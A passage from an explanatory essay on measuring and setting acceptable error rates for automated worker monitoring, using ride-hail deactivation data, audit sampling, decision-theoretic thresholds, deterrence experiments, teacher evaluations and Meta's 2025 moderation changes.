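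A rival organisation, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, surveyed 341 deactivated drivers and got nearly the opposite result. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. These percentages are probably too high for appeals in general, because drivers who had already returned to work had less reason to answer a survey of deactivated drivers. The guild's 90% is probably too high as well, because it counts only cases the guild decided to open.

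The Chicago figure has the broadest denominator, since it includes drivers who never contested their removal. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported city data on more than 30,000 drivers whom platforms had removed between January 2019 and July 2026. About 3.5% of them had returned. An earlier records request, described in NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless*, gave a similar result. Of 20,659 drivers deactivated from 2019 to 2024, 3.7% got back the city licence they need to drive for any app.

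However, the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers Rules* (2020) require platforms to report only permanent deactivations for conduct that raises a public safety concern, such as assault, account sharing or using fraudulent documents. A driver with a late inspection would not normally be on the city's list, which probably explains much of the difference from New York. The rules include a deadline for reporting deactivations but nothing about reinstatements, so some reinstatements may be missing. Since annual deactivations rose by 1,300% over the five years to 2024, many drivers on the list lost access recently and have had less time to return. In Seattle, half the drivers who were eventually reactivated had waited more than 111 days.

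All three rates could describe the same platforms. In a hypothetical city, platforms permanently remove 30,000 drivers over safety or fraud and suspend many others over paperwork. A guild takes mostly paperwork cases, while a resolution centre takes a more even mix of the two.

| Who is counting | Cases in the count | Reinstated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guild | 4,000 paperwork, 400 safety or fraud | 3,700 + 260 | 90% |
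| Resolution centre | 560 paperwork, 440 safety or fraud | 530 + 270 | 80% |
| City | 30,000 safety or fraud | 260 + 270 + 520 who returned without help | 3.5% |

These numbers would be the same whether 2,000 or 20,000 of the removed drivers were innocent. The city's 3.5% could be a minimum for the wrongful share only if every reinstatement corrected a mistake, and Covington's case shows that this is not safe to assume.

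### Checking the cases that nobody contested

Estimating the error rate requires checking randomly chosen cases instead of waiting for complaints. In their replies to the Chicago and New York reports, Uber and Lyft described how they review deactivations, but neither gave an error rate. According to its abstract, *Deactivation with and without Representation* was the first research on deactivation in app-based work to use verified deactivation data, but those data covered contested cases.

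Blind re-review measures false positives. The employer draws a random sample from its full log of flags, including those that nobody contested, and removes the monitor's score, the original decision and the outcome of any appeal. It mixes in some unflagged cases, because reviewers who know that every case was flagged may expect the workers to be guilty. Two people then judge each case separately against the written definition. The employer should publish how often they disagree alongside the error rate, because a claimed error rate of 1% means little if they disagree about 15% of cases. Some cases will lack the evidence for a judgement, so the employer should report the error rate twice, once counting those cases as correct flags and once counting them as wrongful ones.

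Suppose a monitor makes a million checks in a month and raises 1,200 flags. Reviewers examine a random sample of 400 flags and find that 300 (75%) are wrong. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the month produced roughly 850 to 950 wrongful flags. Nearly all the checks were of innocent conduct, so the false-positive rate is about 0.09%. Every false positive is in the log of flags, so the employer doesn't have to search the million checks to find them.

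Re-review works only if the second reviewers are better informed than the first. Uber also wrongly rejected the new licence of a Chicago driver, Moises Butron, according to ABC7 Chicago. The new licence lacked the middle initial shown on his old one. A second reviewer looking at the same two images might make the same mistake, and the audit would then record the flag as correct. Asking the office that issued the licence would settle whether it was.

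Measuring misses requires a random check of unflagged work, which takes more effort because misses are so rare. In the courier example, 10 fraudsters are hidden among 9,712 unflagged couriers. An auditor who investigates 300 of these couriers at random has a 73% chance of finding no fraudsters. That result would still be compatible with about 97 undetected fraudsters, which would put the miss rate at 52% rather than the true 10%. The auditor can get a better estimate by checking more of the couriers who scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to match the whole workforce. The sample must still include a few couriers with the lowest scores, or the audit will never find kinds of fraud that do not raise a courier's score.

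The employer can plant test cases whose answers it already knows, so it doesn't have to work out the truth afterwards. It sends them through the same process as real cases. To test for misses, it could have a volunteer log in to someone else's account with that person's agreement. To test for false positives, it could use innocent cases that resemble known mistakes, such as a valid temporary licence, a licence in a married name or a login from a new phone. Gregory Hardin, a driver interviewed by Walk-Morris, said Uber removed him two weeks after he bought a new iPhone because the company had flagged his account for being logged in on another device.

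Planted cases can also test the human reviewers and the appeal process, if reviewers cannot tell which cases are planted. But they cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and they will include a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary work does. They can therefore reveal weaknesses but cannot replace a random sample for measuring the error rate.

### How many cases to check

A vendor may report that its monitor made no errors on a test set of innocent people. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the set. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

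(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Innocent cases checked, with no errors | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 innocent cases without a single false flag. One false flag raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Planning for a few errors from the start is sensible, because a test that allows none would usually fail a monitor that meets the limit. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would make at least one error in 3,000 cases 78% of the time. The tester should also fix the number of cases in advance. Otherwise a vendor can keep testing until the results look favourable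 and report only the cases up to that point.

The test cases must be innocent, and someone must have established this without using the monitor. They must also resemble the people and conditions the monitor will face. For example, three thousand selfies taken in a bright office are of little use for estimating how often the monitor will be wrong about couriers working in the rain at night.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If a tester checks ten people 300 times each and finds no errors, the 3,000 checks still cover only ten faces. Errors tend to cluster on a minority of people, and a sample of ten could easily include none of those people.

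### Rates by group, by worker and by version

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the 9,900 honest couriers form two equal-sized groups, and the monitor reads one group's faces less accurately.

| | Honest couriers | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| Group B | 4,950 | 148 | 3% |
| Both | 9,900 | 198 | 2% |

The platform could truthfully report an overall false-flag rate of 2% even if an honest courier in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Detecting this difference requires enough cases from each group. If a test set has 3,000 innocent people and 10% of them belong to a minority, finding no false flags among those 300 people rules out only rates above 1% for that minority.

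The share of flags that are wrong should also be reported by group, because it can differ even when the false-positive rate does not. Suppose instead that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest couriers and catches 90% of fraudsters in both groups. If 0.5% of one group and 1.5% of the other commit fraud, about 82% of flags would be wrong in the group with less fraud, compared with 59% in the other. A manager who treats every flag as equally strong evidence would be unfair to the more honest group.

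Reinstatement rates are a poor substitute for these figures. In Seattle, companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour were reinstated more often. The researchers concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. That is a reasonable interpretation, and bias in passengers' complaints or background checks could produce the pattern. But the pattern could also arise if the two groups sought help for different kinds of cases, or if the union's help made more difference to drivers who struggled with the companies' own channels. The Stand's *UW study* (2023) reports that 83% of the drivers surveyed did not speak English as their first language. A blind re-review of a random sample of deactivations from each group would show whether the error rates differ.

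A report should also give the false-positive rate both per check and per worker-year, since each worker is checked many times. If a platform checks every worker 250 times a year and wants to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest workers a year, the rate per check must stay below about 0.004%, assuming errors are independent. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 75,000 checks of honest workers without a false flag. Following 300 randomly chosen honest workers for a year is simpler and produces the same number of checks. If the monitor never flags any of them, the 1% limit holds for workers directly, even if errors cluster on the same people. A platform that cannot wait a year could run the monitor on stored records.

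These measurements apply only to the version of the monitor that produced them. A new model, threshold, rule or set of reviewer instructions can change the error rate, and so can a change in the documents that workers submit. The bug that briefly doubled Meta's false positives would have invalidated any figure measured the month before. An employer can keep a set of known innocent and guilty cases and test each new version on it before release. It should replace some cases regularly, because developers who see the same set often enough will adjust the monitor to suit it. After release, the employer can check a new random sample of flags to see whether the monitor does as well on real work.

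Without such checks, it is hard to tell why deactivations for alleged fraud are rising. In Chicago, Knowles and Green found that alleged use of fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of recorded deactivations in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026. More drivers may have been using fake documents, the platforms may have become better at catching them, or the platforms may have been rejecting more genuine licences, like those of Aiesha Knowles and Butron. The city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, but re-reviewing 400 randomly chosen fraud cases from each year would measure the wrongful share to within about five percentage points.

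Seattle has made some progress towards collecting the necessary records. Its Office of Labor Standards has a reporting guide for app-based work companies that covers statistics for each category of deactivation and a separate report on changes to deactivation policy. With both, an analyst can see whether deactivations jumped after a rule changed, but would still have to examine a sample of the cases to learn whether the additional deactivations were deserved.

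## Setting the acceptable false-positive rate

An employer that has measured its monitoring system's error rates still has to decide whether they are low enough. If it can say how bad each kind of error is, it can work out how sure it must be before penalising someone, and from that the highest false-positive rate it should accept.

### How sure to be before penalising

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged worker is guilty, and *R* the cost ratio. If a missed violation does one unit of harm, a wrongful penalty does *R* units. Penalising the worker is a mistake only if the worker is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*R*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the worker is guilty, so its expected harm is *p*. Penalising is the less harmful choice when

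*p* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means *p* > *R*/(*R* + 1)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute over money, the threshold is 50%.

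The harm of a missed violation here means how much worse things turn out than if the employer had penalised the guilty worker, so it includes any good the penalty would have done, such as stopping further fraud. The values of *R* below are illustrative.

| Penalty | *R* | Guilt must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.1 | 9% |
| Warning | 1 | 50% |
| A month's suspension | 10 | 91% |
| Permanent deactivation | 50 | 98% |

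In the courier example, 90 of the 288 flagged couriers had committed fraud, so a flagged courier has a 31% probability of being guilty. That is high enough to justify a query but not a warning, and far too low for a suspension. Penalising couriers on the flag alone would make sense only if *R* were below 0.45, meaning that a wrongful penalty did less than half as much harm as a missed fraud.

The rule can also be expressed as a minimum strength of evidence. A fraudulent courier is 45 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90% against 2%), a figure known as the likelihood ratio. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal rules amount to setting a minimum for this ratio. With 99 honest couriers for every fraudster and an *R* of 10, the minimum for a suspension is 99 × 10, or 990. The flag's ratio is only 45, so the platform needs further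 evidence that is at least 22 times as likely to turn up if the courier is guilty as if the courier is innocent. A bank record showing that the courier kept refunds meant for customers might be strong enough, but a failure to answer a message would hardly be, since honest people miss messages too.

### The highest rate that breaks even

Some employers penalise every flag automatically. For them the same reasoning gives a limit on the false-positive rate. Using the earlier symbols, the penalties prevent (1 − *m*)*b* units of harm per worker by catching the guilty, and do *f*(1 − *b*)*R* units by hitting the innocent. The two are equal when

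*f* = (1 − *m*)*b* / [(1 − *b*)*R*]

With a detection rate of 90%, a base rate of 1% and an *R* of 10, the break-even false-positive rate is about 0.09%. At that rate, the monitor would flag 9 honest couriers a month along with 90 fraudsters, and the harm from 9 wrongful suspensions, at 10 units each, would cancel the benefit of 90 correct ones. The platform's actual rate of 2% is about 22 times this limit.

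A more severe penalty lowers the limit, so multiplying *R* by ten divides the limit by ten. A higher base rate raises the limit almost in proportion. The detection rate is 90% throughout the table.

| Base rate | Query (*R* = 0.1) | Warning (*R* = 1) | Suspension (*R* = 10) | Deactivation (*R* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
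| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

The 100% limit means that when a tenth of couriers commit fraud and a query is so small a burden, the platform might as well question everybody. A platform that deactivates people for something only one in a thousand does can acceptably flag only about one honest person in 55,000, and it would have great difficulty proving that its monitor was that accurate. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor meets even the 0.09% limit takes about 3,300 honest test cases without a false flag. Meeting the deactivation limit at the same base rate as that 0.09% limit takes about 16,500.

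An employer should also recalculate the limit periodically. If suspensions deter nine tenths of the fraudsters, the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the limit falls from 0.09% to 0.009%, so a previously acceptable monitor may stop being acceptable.

These limits are ceilings, not targets. At the ceiling, the monitor does exactly as much harm as good, and the employer would do better to switch it off and save the cost of running it. The average also conceals weak flags among strong ones. Suppose the 99 couriers flagged at the 0.09% rate fall into two groups, according to how suspicious the monitor found them:

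| Monitor's score | Fraudsters | Honest | Harm prevented | Harm done | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the threshold | 80 | 1 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Just above the threshold | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 | −70 |
| All flags | 90 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Overall, 91% of the flags are correct, which just meets the standard for a suspension. But only 56% of the 18 flags in the second row are correct. If the platform raised the threshold enough to remove them, it would miss 10 more fraudsters but gain 70 units overall, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. The test for the best rate is therefore whether the least suspicious people flagged are guilty often enough, rather than whether flagged people are on average.

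### How much worse is a wrongful penalty?

All these results depend on *R*, which nobody can get directly from a dataset. One way to estimate *R* is to put both harms in money. Suppose an undetected fraudster costs the platform and its customers $200 a month, and a month's suspension costs an honest courier $2,000 in earnings. *R* is then 10, or higher if one accounts for $2,000 mattering more to a courier than to a company.

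The answer changes if the platform counts only its own losses. If replacing a suspended courier costs it $60, its private *R* is 0.3, and it will suspend anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds 23%. A flag that is right 31% of the time is then enough for a suspension. According to former managers, Amazon applied a similar ratio when it decided not to pay people to investigate wrongful firings.

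The best-known figure for *R* comes from the 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating a wrongful penalty as ten times as bad as a miss gives the 91% standard. The figure is a weighting of the two errors, though it is easy to misread as a target for how many of each a system should make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a probability threshold does not guarantee ten misses for each wrongful penalty, because the ratio also depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come up. Of the couriers flagged at the 0.09% rate, 91% were guilty, yet the monitor made 9 wrongful flags and 10 misses, a ratio of nearly one to one. A ten-to-one ratio also doesn't show that a monitor works well, since one that missed all 100 fraudsters and flagged ten honest couriers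 at random would achieve it.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), a law review article, argues that none of the usual justifications for the principle is satisfactory. It objects, among other things, that the principle reinforces a failure of the political process that hurts defendants and the rest of society, possibly enough to cancel the benefits. In reply, *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* points out that nobody insists on a ratio of exactly ten to one, and defends the more general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. According to *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, the reply also holds that many of these political forces would exist whichever kind of error the system favoured. The dispute is mostly about legislators, prosecutors and voters, so little of it applies to a delivery platform. But an employer should still have to justify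 the ratio it chooses, and the fact that ten is traditional is a poor justification.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow objects to choosing a ratio before looking at the consequences. In *Burden of Proof* he compares courts with doctors. A doctor deciding whom to treat asks how likely the disease is, how much the treatment helps those who have it and how much it hurts those who don't. No doctor would start from a rule that it is better for ten sick patients to go untreated than for one healthy patient to suffer side effects. On this view *R* is the result of a calculation, and it should differ between a mild treatment and a dangerous one, or between a warning and a deactivation.

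The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on how much a punishment costs to carry out. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that because punishing is expensive, a court has reason to avoid wrongful convictions even if it considers them no worse than wrongful acquittals. They quote the judge and economist Richard Posner, who reasoned that a false conviction wastes the cost of a prison term while a false acquittal saves it. This consideration protects workers less than defendants, because deactivating an account costs a platform almost nothing.

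Surveys do not settle the value of *R* either, because the answer depends on how researchers ask. Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) examined surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, most of whom thought false convictions and false acquittals equally bad. *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, puts the share at 63%, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals worse. Mock jurors who held either of these views were more likely to convict. In a later study of a burglary trial, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's saying did not change that.

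People seem more protective of the innocent when they must divide a limited resource. ELS Blog's *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Stanton Hudja and colleagues gave students and members of the public a fixed number of points to divide between reducing wrongful convictions and reducing wrongful acquittals. Without any legal or moral instruction, most put more points towards preventing wrongful convictions, though some did the opposite or sought a balance. Hanson (2024), in *What Priority The Innocent?*, reports a poll in which the median answer was that about eight guilty people should go free to save one innocent person, and asks whether such large ratios make sense.

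An employer can run the calculation with the lowest and highest values of *R* that anyone affected would defend, and it needs to settle the disagreement only if the two lead to different decisions. People who think the two errors are equally bad have an *R* of 1 and should demand a probability of guilt above 50%. Hanson's poll implies a threshold of 89%, and Blackstone's ratio 91%. A flag from the courier platform carries a 31% probability of guilt, which is below all three thresholds.

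Some people would reject the calculation itself. A courier suspended for a fraud he did not commit has lost a month's income so that other people could lose less to fraudsters. He did not deserve this, even if total harm fell, and he never agreed to the exchange. Mario Gunther, a writer on the philosophy of legal proof, tries to bring this concern into decision theory by basing the threshold for a guilty verdict on considerations of justice, including how severe an undeserved punishment would be, rather than on general welfare. This keeps the formula but changes what goes into *R*, so a longer undeserved suspension counts as a greater wrong even if it does no more harm to society.

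Others would refuse to justify punishing innocent workers by any benefit it brings. Taken literally, that would rule out all penalties, since every monitor and every human judge makes mistakes. A more workable version limits how an employer may treat someone who might be innocent. It accepts that some errors will remain after a careful inquiry, but doesn't let the employer skip the inquiry because errors cost little. The employer would then owe a worker the chance to answer an accusation, and compensation if it turned out to be false, even where a cost-benefit calculation favoured automatic suspension. The two approaches often agree on what to do about a weak flag, but differ when the evidence is strong and an inquiry would cost more than the harm it prevents.

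### When missed violations hurt other people

In the cases discussed so far, a missed violation has only cost a platform and its customers money. Other violations endanger people. A drunk ride-hailing driver may injure a passenger, and a warehouse worker who drives a forklift recklessly may injure a colleague. Like wrongly penalised workers, these victims did nothing wrong, and they have no more say in the monitor's threshold than the workers do.

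The formula can reflect this through a lower *R*. Suppose a monitor detects signs of drunkenness in a driver's steering, and leaving a drunk driver on the road does ten times as much harm, on average, as sending a sober one home for the night. Then *R* is 0.1 and the required probability is 9%. If a flag is right 31% of the time, ending the shift is clearly the right decision, even though more than two thirds of the drivers sent home would be sober.

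Weak evidence that a driver is a danger to passengers may justify a short suspension, but not deactivation. By the next morning, the employer can test the driver, look at footage or ask the passenger. The need to act on weak evidence lasts only until the employer can get better evidence, while a deactivation may last for years. An employer that cites passenger safety to defend a high false-positive rate should therefore be able to explain why a short suspension, preferably with pay, would not have protected passengers equally well.

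When an accusation is serious, a miss is usually more harmful, which lowers *R*, but the penalty also tends to be harsher and the damage to the worker's reputation worse, which raises it. Legal scholars disagree about whether the standard of proof should vary with the charge. Criminal courts apply the same standard to war crimes and petty theft, as Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. Employers have more freedom to vary their standard, and it makes sense for them to do so, since their penalties range from a message to the loss of a livelihood.

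Protecting workers from wrongful penalties can also protect the public. The Wilson Center's researchers note that when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the guilty person goes free. A platform that blames a stolen parcel on the wrong courier has probably stopped looking for the thief, so the penalty causes the harm of both a false positive and a false negative. This does not apply when no offence occurred, as when a camera detects a stop sign that isn't there.

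Employers who want to tolerate more wrongful penalties for the sake of safety should also count the cases their monitoring misses. Laudan (2015) argues in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* that data collected for other purposes can be used to estimate roughly how often violent offenders escape conviction. An employer could similarly use accident reports, insurance claims and passengers' complaints to check how many of the workers responsible had gone unflagged. Without such figures, others cannot check the employer's claims about how much harm the missed cases cause.

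### Wrongful penalties and the incentive to comply

Harsh monitors have another defence, which is that they deter. But wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, because they reduce the reward for obeying the rules. A worker who breaks a rule faces a penalty with a probability equal to the detection rate, and a worker who obeys it faces one with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. Only the difference gives a reason to obey:

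incentive to comply = (detection rate − false-positive rate) × penalty

If every flag brought a $2,000 suspension, the courier monitor would create an incentive to avoid fraud of (0.90 − 0.02) × $2,000, or $1,760 a month. A courier who cared only about the average outcome would commit fraud if it paid more than that. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the incentive would drop to $1,400.

The economist Ivan Png published a model of this kind in 1986. In it, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point weakens the incentive exactly as much as raising the miss rate by one point. This result became a standard part of the economics of law enforcement, including the work of Polinsky and Shavell.

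However, equal changes in the two rates affect very different numbers of people. Among the 10,000 couriers, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point means 99 more honest couriers are penalised, while raising the miss rate by one point means one more fraudster escapes. A platform interested only in deterrence would accept the 99 wrongful penalties to catch that one fraudster. Deterrence therefore gives employers only a weak reason to avoid wrongful penalties when violations are rare, and the main argument for a low false-positive rate remains the harm to the people penalised.

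The effect of false positives on deterrence matters more when errors fall repeatedly on the same workers. If the software rejects a courier's face every month whatever he does, his false-positive rate equals his detection rate, so he has no incentive to comply. The 2% average would hide this.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) gives reasons why wrongful punishment might do more damage than Png's model predicts. Risk-averse people will be especially reluctant to be honest if honesty could cost them money they already have. People may also feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. Finally, rules guide behaviour partly by showing people what is right, and this effect survives when an offender escapes but not when someone who obeyed is punished.

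Researchers at the University of Milan–Bicocca used a game to test how errors in punishment affect theft. A student could take €10 from a stranger or leave the money alone. A thief who was caught paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen €10, and an honest student might be fined by mistake. In the first study, 48 students each made the choice under several combinations of error rates. They started with €10 in the combinations described here. When the system made no errors, 29.2% stole. That share was 81.3% when half of thieves escaped the fine, 86.5% when half of honest students paid it, and 77.1% when both error rates were 25%.

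The difference between the two kinds of error in that study was small and only marginally significant. The second study had 144 new students, who each made one choice under one set of conditions.

| Error | Starting money | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | 75.0% |
| Half of honest students are fined | €10 | 91.7% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | 94.4% |
| Half of honest students are fined | €20 | 77.8% |

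The first two rows suggest that wrongful fines do more damage than misses, as the theory predicted. The other two show why. Students stole most when losing the €10 at stake would leave them with nothing, whichever error the system made. Fewer stole when they were sure of keeping at least €10. Rizzolli and Stanca concluded that the gap came from how much the money mattered to the students rather than from a special aversion to injustice. If that holds outside the laboratory, wrongful penalties will weaken the incentive most for workers without savings.

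These effect sizes are of little use to an employer because the fine was the same as the sum stolen. Even with a perfect system, thieves broke even on average, and any error made theft profitable. A courier who risks $2,000 for a $200 fraud stands to lose far more than they would gain, so a 2% false-positive rate will not make the fraud worthwhile. The experiment also used error rates of 25% and 50%, far higher than most employers would acknowledge.

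*Loss averse agents and lenient supervisors in performance appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) reports an experiment on pay that comes closer to ordinary work. Participants did a task for piece rates and then said whether they would accept each of three contracts. Under the first, their effort was always judged correctly. Under the second, people who had earned a reward were sometimes denied it, and under the third, people who had not earned one sometimes received it. One contract was then drawn at random, and those who had accepted it could carry out the task. Denying earned rewards reduced effort significantly more than giving unearned ones, although under standard theory the two should be equally bad when their error rates add up to the same total. The delivery drivers who could lose a bonus over a single camera event faced the kind of contract that sometimes denies earned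 rewards.

Some scholars dispute that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Isaac Ehrlich's point that onlookers may take an innocent person's conviction for a guilty person's, and so overestimate the chance of getting caught. On a platform, this effect would last only while couriers believed its accusations, and workers who compare notes on internet forums may soon stop believing them. Rizzolli and Stanca also cite Henrik Lando, who argued that convicting the wrong person for a real crime has no effect on deterrence. Someone who might be blamed for another person's theft runs that risk whether or not he steals himself, so it gives him no reason to steal. Lando's argument applies when somebody did steal a parcel, but not when the monitor wrongly flags a worker's own innocent conduct as a violation, as with a rejected selfie or an imaginary stop sign.

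Errors make the job worse even when they don't change the incentive to obey. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994 that legal errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. An honest courier can avoid a wrongful suspension by working for someone else, but a fraudster who expects to escape detection has less reason to leave. A monitor with many false positives could therefore raise the share of fraudsters among the couriers who stay.

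### Teachers and test scores

American researchers have calculated error rates in unusual detail for decisions about which teachers to keep. Several school systems wanted to use "value-added" measures, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test-score gains, in these decisions. This raised the question of how often a low score would wrongly label a teacher as weak. Such errors work in the same way as false flags for misconduct, although the measures assess teaching performance.

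Goldhaber and Loeb (2013), in *What Do We Know About the Tradeoffs Associated with Teacher Misclassifications*, describe data on North Carolina teachers' scores before and after tenure. Of the teachers whose early mathematics scores were in the bottom fifth, only 32% were in the bottom fifth later. At that rate, if a district with 1,000 teachers dismissed the bottom fifth, it would dismiss 200 people, of whom 64 would have remained in that group and 136 would not have. The wrongful share of dismissals is 68%, while the false-positive rate is 17% (136 of the 800 teachers who were not weak in the long run). Goldhaber and Loeb call the 68% a "false negative rate", contrary to their own definitions, which is another example of specialists confusing these terms.

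Dismissing all 200 would break even at an *R* of 0.47, which means that keeping a weak teacher does about twice as much harm as dismissing an adequate one. The harm could be that large, because a teacher has perhaps 25 pupils a year and a weak one who stays may set back hundreds over a career. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* makes the general point that pupils' and teachers' interests do not always coincide, and that a rule designed to protect teachers from misclassification may harm pupils.

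Flagging more teachers catches more of the weak ones but also wrongly flags more of the others. When Goldhaber and Loeb widened the flagged group from the bottom fifth to the bottom two fifths, the miss rate fell from 68% to 31%, but about 70% of the flagged teachers did not belong in the bottom fifth. They report the share wrongly flagged before the change as both 68% and 56%, so it is unclear how much that share rose.

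The measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, compared teachers' single-year results with their whole careers in several urban districts, using teachers with at least six years of data. Three quarters of those who ranked at the 25th percentile in one year had below-average careers. By that standard only a quarter of low scores were misleading, against 68% in North Carolina. But "below average" is much easier to prove than "in the bottom fifth", since about half of all teachers are below average, and few people would dismiss someone for it. An employer could likewise make the same monitor look more accurate by choosing a milder definition of the violation while keeping the penalty unchanged.

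Goldhaber and Loeb note that few of the teachers wrongly classed as ineffective turned out to be very effective, and that many ended up in the next-lowest group. Pupils lose little when a teacher slightly above the cut-off is dismissed, but the dismissal is as bad for that teacher as it would be for a much better one. The size of the error therefore affects only the pupils' part of the cost ratio.

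More data reduces errors. According to *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, comparing a teacher with the average has an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. A district can wait for more evidence, but if the teacher is weak, two more classes of pupils will be taught badly in the meantime. A platform that checks its couriers daily can often double its evidence in weeks, so waiting does much less harm, provided that the new checks do not just repeat the old mistake.

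A bad error rate is also not a sufficient reason to abandon a measure, because the employer will have to use something else, even if that means renewing every contract automatically or leaving the choice to principals. Schools, for example, already relied on licensing tests. In the data that Goldhaber and Loeb cite, 2.8% of teachers who scored below the cut-off on such a test later had very low value-added scores, compared with 1.8% of those who passed. Used to detect very weak teachers, the test would have wrongly flagged 97% of those who failed it and missed 84% of the very weak ones. This comparison is partly unfair to the licensing test, because it judges the test by value-added scores, which have errors of their own and reflect only what pupils' tests measure.

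Chicago tried the last of these. A new contract let principals dismiss teachers without tenure for any reason, with no documents or hearing, and the dismissal rate rose from roughly 10% to just under 20%. Principals were more likely to dismiss teachers who were often absent or had low value-added scores, which suggests they were not choosing at random. But other schools in the district rehired more than half of the dismissed teachers within a year. Either many of the dismissals were mistakes, or the rehirings were, or the teachers suited one school better than another. For the teachers, a new job in the same district made dismissal far less harmful. A courier who loses an account has no such protection if the other platforms buy their checks from the same supplier, so the platform should use a higher *R*.

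## Moving the threshold: evidence from content moderation

Few employers disclose how much error they tolerate, and even fewer publish the results of changing it. Meta did both for content moderation in 2025. It raised the threshold at which its software removes posts from Facebook and Instagram, then released figures on mistaken removals and on the harmful content that users still saw.

### From a score to a closed account

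Meta uses classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post or account is to break a particular rule. According to Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), this estimate determines whether the software acts without waiting for a person. When a violation is less certain, Meta may show the post to fewer people ("demotion") or send it to a human reviewer.

When Meta removes a post, it can also add a strike to the account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, describes how strikes lead to penalties. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. Meta closes an account that collects too many, with a separate limit for severe strikes. It can also close an account over a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.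 Instagram has few penalties between a warning and closure. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live for a while. Users need more than 1,000 followers to broadcast live, so this penalty has no effect on many accounts.

Creators and sellers can lose income at any of these stages, since even a demoted post reaches fewer customers. Meta can also leave an account open but stop it earning. In the first half of 2025 it withdrew its money-making tools from 298,589 publishers and creators on Instagram in the EU, in every case automatically, and recorded no complaints from them. Over the same period it demoted more than 1.8 million Instagram posts for nudity or sexual activity but received only 489 complaints, over half of which succeeded. The low number of complaints is poor evidence of accuracy, because a creator whose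 audience shrinks may not realise that Meta demoted a post.

### The change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would no longer scan for every type of rule violation. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, they would look only for illegal content and high-severity violations, and Meta would wait for a user to report anything less serious. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing a post.

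Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that, excluding large-scale spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company was removing millions of items a day at the time. Over the next three months, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It also relaxed its rules on hate speech and misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

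A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate. Switching a filter off eliminates its false positives, but every violation then goes undetected until a user reports it. Better signals can reduce both kinds of error.

### Fewer mistakes, more violent content

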